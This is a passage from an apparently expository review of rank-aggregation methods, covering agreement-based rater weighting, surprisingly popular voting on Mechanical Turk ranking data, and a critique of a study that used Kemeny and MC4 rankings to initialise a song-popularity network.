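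Errors that are not independent cause trouble even when raters get most answers right. Suppose the truth is A, B, C and nearly everyone submits A, C, B. A rater who submits B, A, C has one pair wrong, and a rater who submits C, B, A has all three wrong, but both are at distance 2 from the crowd's ranking. For rankings, Meir and colleagues can guarantee only that, given enough data, a rater with less than the average error will look better than one with more than three times the average. They also acknowledge that a group of raters can raise their own weights by submitting similar ballots.

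The default version of the method weights raters roughly in proportion to their average agreement with the others. In the crowd with 80 guessers, that agreement is 0.536 for an informed rater and 0.5 for a guesser, so the two get nearly equal weights. An earlier version, *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, also solves the formula above for f and then applies the log-odds weights. A guesser's distance is 0.5 on average, which gives f = 0.5 and a weight of zero for any value of μ the program uses.

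The researchers tested the method on the puzzle and dot rankings collected by Mao and colleagues, on rankings of buildings by height, and on simulated ballots. In one simulation, 20 per cent of the raters were accurate and the rest were close to guessing. The table shows some of the results with ten raters and four items. The score is the change in error relative to equal weights, divided by the sum of the two errors, so −20 per cent means about a third less error.

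| Data and voting rule | Weights from agreement | The same, repeated | Weights from a close-knit core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, mostly guessers, Borda | −4% | −10% | −24% |
| Puzzles, 7 moves, Borda | −15% | −20% | −7% |
| Puzzles, 9 moves, Borda | −5% | −1% | +48% |
| Dots, steps of 3, Borda | −1% | +1% | +7% |
| Buildings, Copeland | −27% | −27% | −7% |

The repeated version recalculates each rater's average distance, giving more weight to the raters who did well in the previous round. The last column shows a method by Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi that looks for a group of raters who agree closely. It was best when most raters were guessing and the rest were good, but it did badly on some of the human rankings. Weighting by agreement had smaller effects and seldom did harm. It hardly helped with the dots, presumably because people differ less in how well they judge dots than in how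 hard they work on a puzzle.

Meir and colleagues tested the Kemeny rule among others and report that weighting the raters improved it only slightly. Weighting improved simpler rules more. Returning the ballot of the rater with the highest estimated skill did better than the Kemeny rule with equal weights. They did not test a Markov chain.

### Asking raters what others will say

Prelec, Seung and McCoy introduced *surprisingly popular voting* in 2017 for cases where most people are wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The winner is the answer that is more common than people predicted.

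Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, explain the surprisingly popular method with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes. Suppose 60 per cent answer yes and expect 90 per cent of others to agree. The 40 per cent who answer no know the mistake is common and expect 60 per cent to say yes. The average prediction is then 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 per cent for yes, which leaves 22 per cent for no. Since 40 per cent actually answer no, "no" is surprisingly popular.

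The formal rule for two answers compares two products. "No" wins if

(share answering no) × (share that no-voters expect to say yes) > (share answering yes) × (share that yes-voters expect to say no)

Here the products are 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. An answer gains when its supporters expect many people to disagree with them. In the earlier example with misled raters, 48 per cent are right on average, so the right order wins if its supporters expect at least 1.09 times as much opposition as the other side's supporters do.

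Prelec, Seung and McCoy proved that the method finds the right answer as the number of raters grows, even if most of them are wrong. The proof assumes that raters reason correctly about how likely others are to make each mistake. In practice, the people who know the answer have to realise that many others don't. An expert who thinks the answer is common knowledge contributes little more than an ordinary vote.

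For rankings, the original method would require each person to predict how common every possible order will be, or 24 percentages for four items and 3.6 million for ten. Hosseini and colleagues ask only for a predicted top item or a predicted ranking, and apply the method to each pair separately. They convert the predicted order of a pair into a predicted percentage using two parameters fitted on questions with known answers. The pairwise results can form a cycle, as ordinary majorities can.

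They recruited 720 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each of the 60 questions listed four countries to rank by population, four films by box-office earnings or four paintings by auction price. On average, people's rankings were about as accurate as random ones, with around three of the six pairs wrong. Surprisingly popular voting with ranked votes and ranked predictions did better than plurality, Borda's rule, Copeland's rule, maximin and two runoff methods, although those rules used three times as many ballots. (The researchers set aside 15 questions for fitting the two parameters, but a footnote says that the reported errors average over all 60, so the advantage may be slightly overstated.)

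Detailed predictions helped more than detailed votes. Asking raters for their top choice and a predicted ranking gave clearly better results than asking for a full ranking and a predicted top choice, and took about as long.

*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) released a larger dataset of 12,384 responses from 1,152 people. Of these, 720 ranked four items at a time and appear to be the participants of the 2021 study. The other 432 saw five at a time. The table compares Copeland's rule on the votes alone with the same rule after surprisingly popular voting has chosen an order for each set of items. The figures are Kendall correlations with the truth, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is the exact reverse.

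| Task | What people submitted | Votes only | With predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order all 50 items, shown four at a time | Ranking and predicted ranking | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Order all 36 items, shown five at a time | Top three and predicted ranking | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Order the four items shown | Ranking and predicted ranking | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Order the five items shown | Top three and predicted ranking | 0.04 | 0.88 |

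In the first row, the share of pairs in the right order rises from about 57 to 77 per cent. The gains were largest where the votes were worst. For sets of four paintings, the votes alone had an average correlation of −0.10 with the truth, so the majority was wrong more often than right. Adding ranked predictions raised the correlation to 0.56.

The results for all 50 or 36 items depend on how the researchers chose the questions. Neighbouring items in each set were six places apart in the true order, so item 1 could appear with items 7, 13 and 19 but never with item 2. The items therefore form six groups with no comparisons between them. At most 9 per cent of the pairs among the 50 items appeared together, and at most 13 per cent among the 36. Copeland's rule can still merge the groups fairly well, because each group is evenly spread along the true order and an item's record within its group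 indicates its overall position. A user with a real list couldn't space the items this way without already knowing their true order. The results for the items shown together don't have this problem.

Neither study tested the Kemeny rule or a Markov chain, and applying them to the full lists from this design would teach us little. With no comparisons between the six groups, every way of interleaving them has the same total disagreement, so there would be a huge number of Kemeny rankings, and a random walk without jumps could never leave the group where it started. Within a set of four or five items, either method could use the pairwise results of surprisingly popular voting as input, and the Kemeny rule would give a ranking even when those results form a cycle.

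### Lay rankings of song features

*Quantifying Human Bias and Knowledge to guide ML models during Training*, an early study, used both the Kemeny rule and MC4 to combine rankings from people without special knowledge. It is about training a program to predict which songs are popular on Spotify when the training data contain too many hits or too few. The researchers showed volunteers 20 songs with features such as tempo, loudness and danceability, and asked them to rank the features by importance. They combined the rankings with each method, scaled the results to between −1 and 1, and used them as the starting weights of a small neural network, in place of the usual random weights.

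They trained each network on 500 songs, for either 50 or 200 passes through the data. The full dataset had 6,400 songs, half of them popular, and they kept a fifth of it for testing.

| Popular songs in training data | Passes | MC4 | Kemeny | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 58.2% | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| 20% | 200 | 62.7% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| 40% | 50 | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.1% |
| 40% | 200 | 69.8% | 75.6% | 69.4% |
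| 60% | 50 | 79.8% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| 60% | 200 | 75.9% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| 80% | 50 | 73.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |
| 80% | 200 | 72.0% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

MC4 gave higher accuracy than Kemeny in five of the eight settings and lower accuracy in three. Eight tosses of a fair coin would give at least five heads 36 per cent of the time. Kemeny has the higher average accuracy over the settings, at 71.1 per cent, compared with 70.9 for MC4 and 70.6 for random weights. In five of the eight settings, MC4 and Kemeny differ by at most 1.1 percentage points, or 14 of the 1,280 test songs. Training the same network twice can easily produce differences of that size, and the researchers do not report how much accuracy varies between runs.

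Even with a clear difference in accuracy, we couldn't tell which method had combined the volunteers' rankings better. There is no ground-truth ranking of the features to compare the combined rankings with, and a network can change its starting weights during training. A worse ranking could happen to be a better starting point. The paper also doesn't give the number of volunteers or the two combined rankings, which may have been nearly the same.

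It isn't clear what the program computed, either. In the printed formula for the transition matrix, an entry is −1 if a certain count is zero, 0 if the count is positive and 1 if it is negative. A count is never negative, so every entry is −1 or 0, and dividing by the number of features gives negative probabilities, which a random walk cannot have. The program may have used a correct version, but nobody can reconstruct it from the paper. The printed distance for the Kemeny rule also has an extra factor, apparently from a variant that compares larger sets of candidates instead of pairs.
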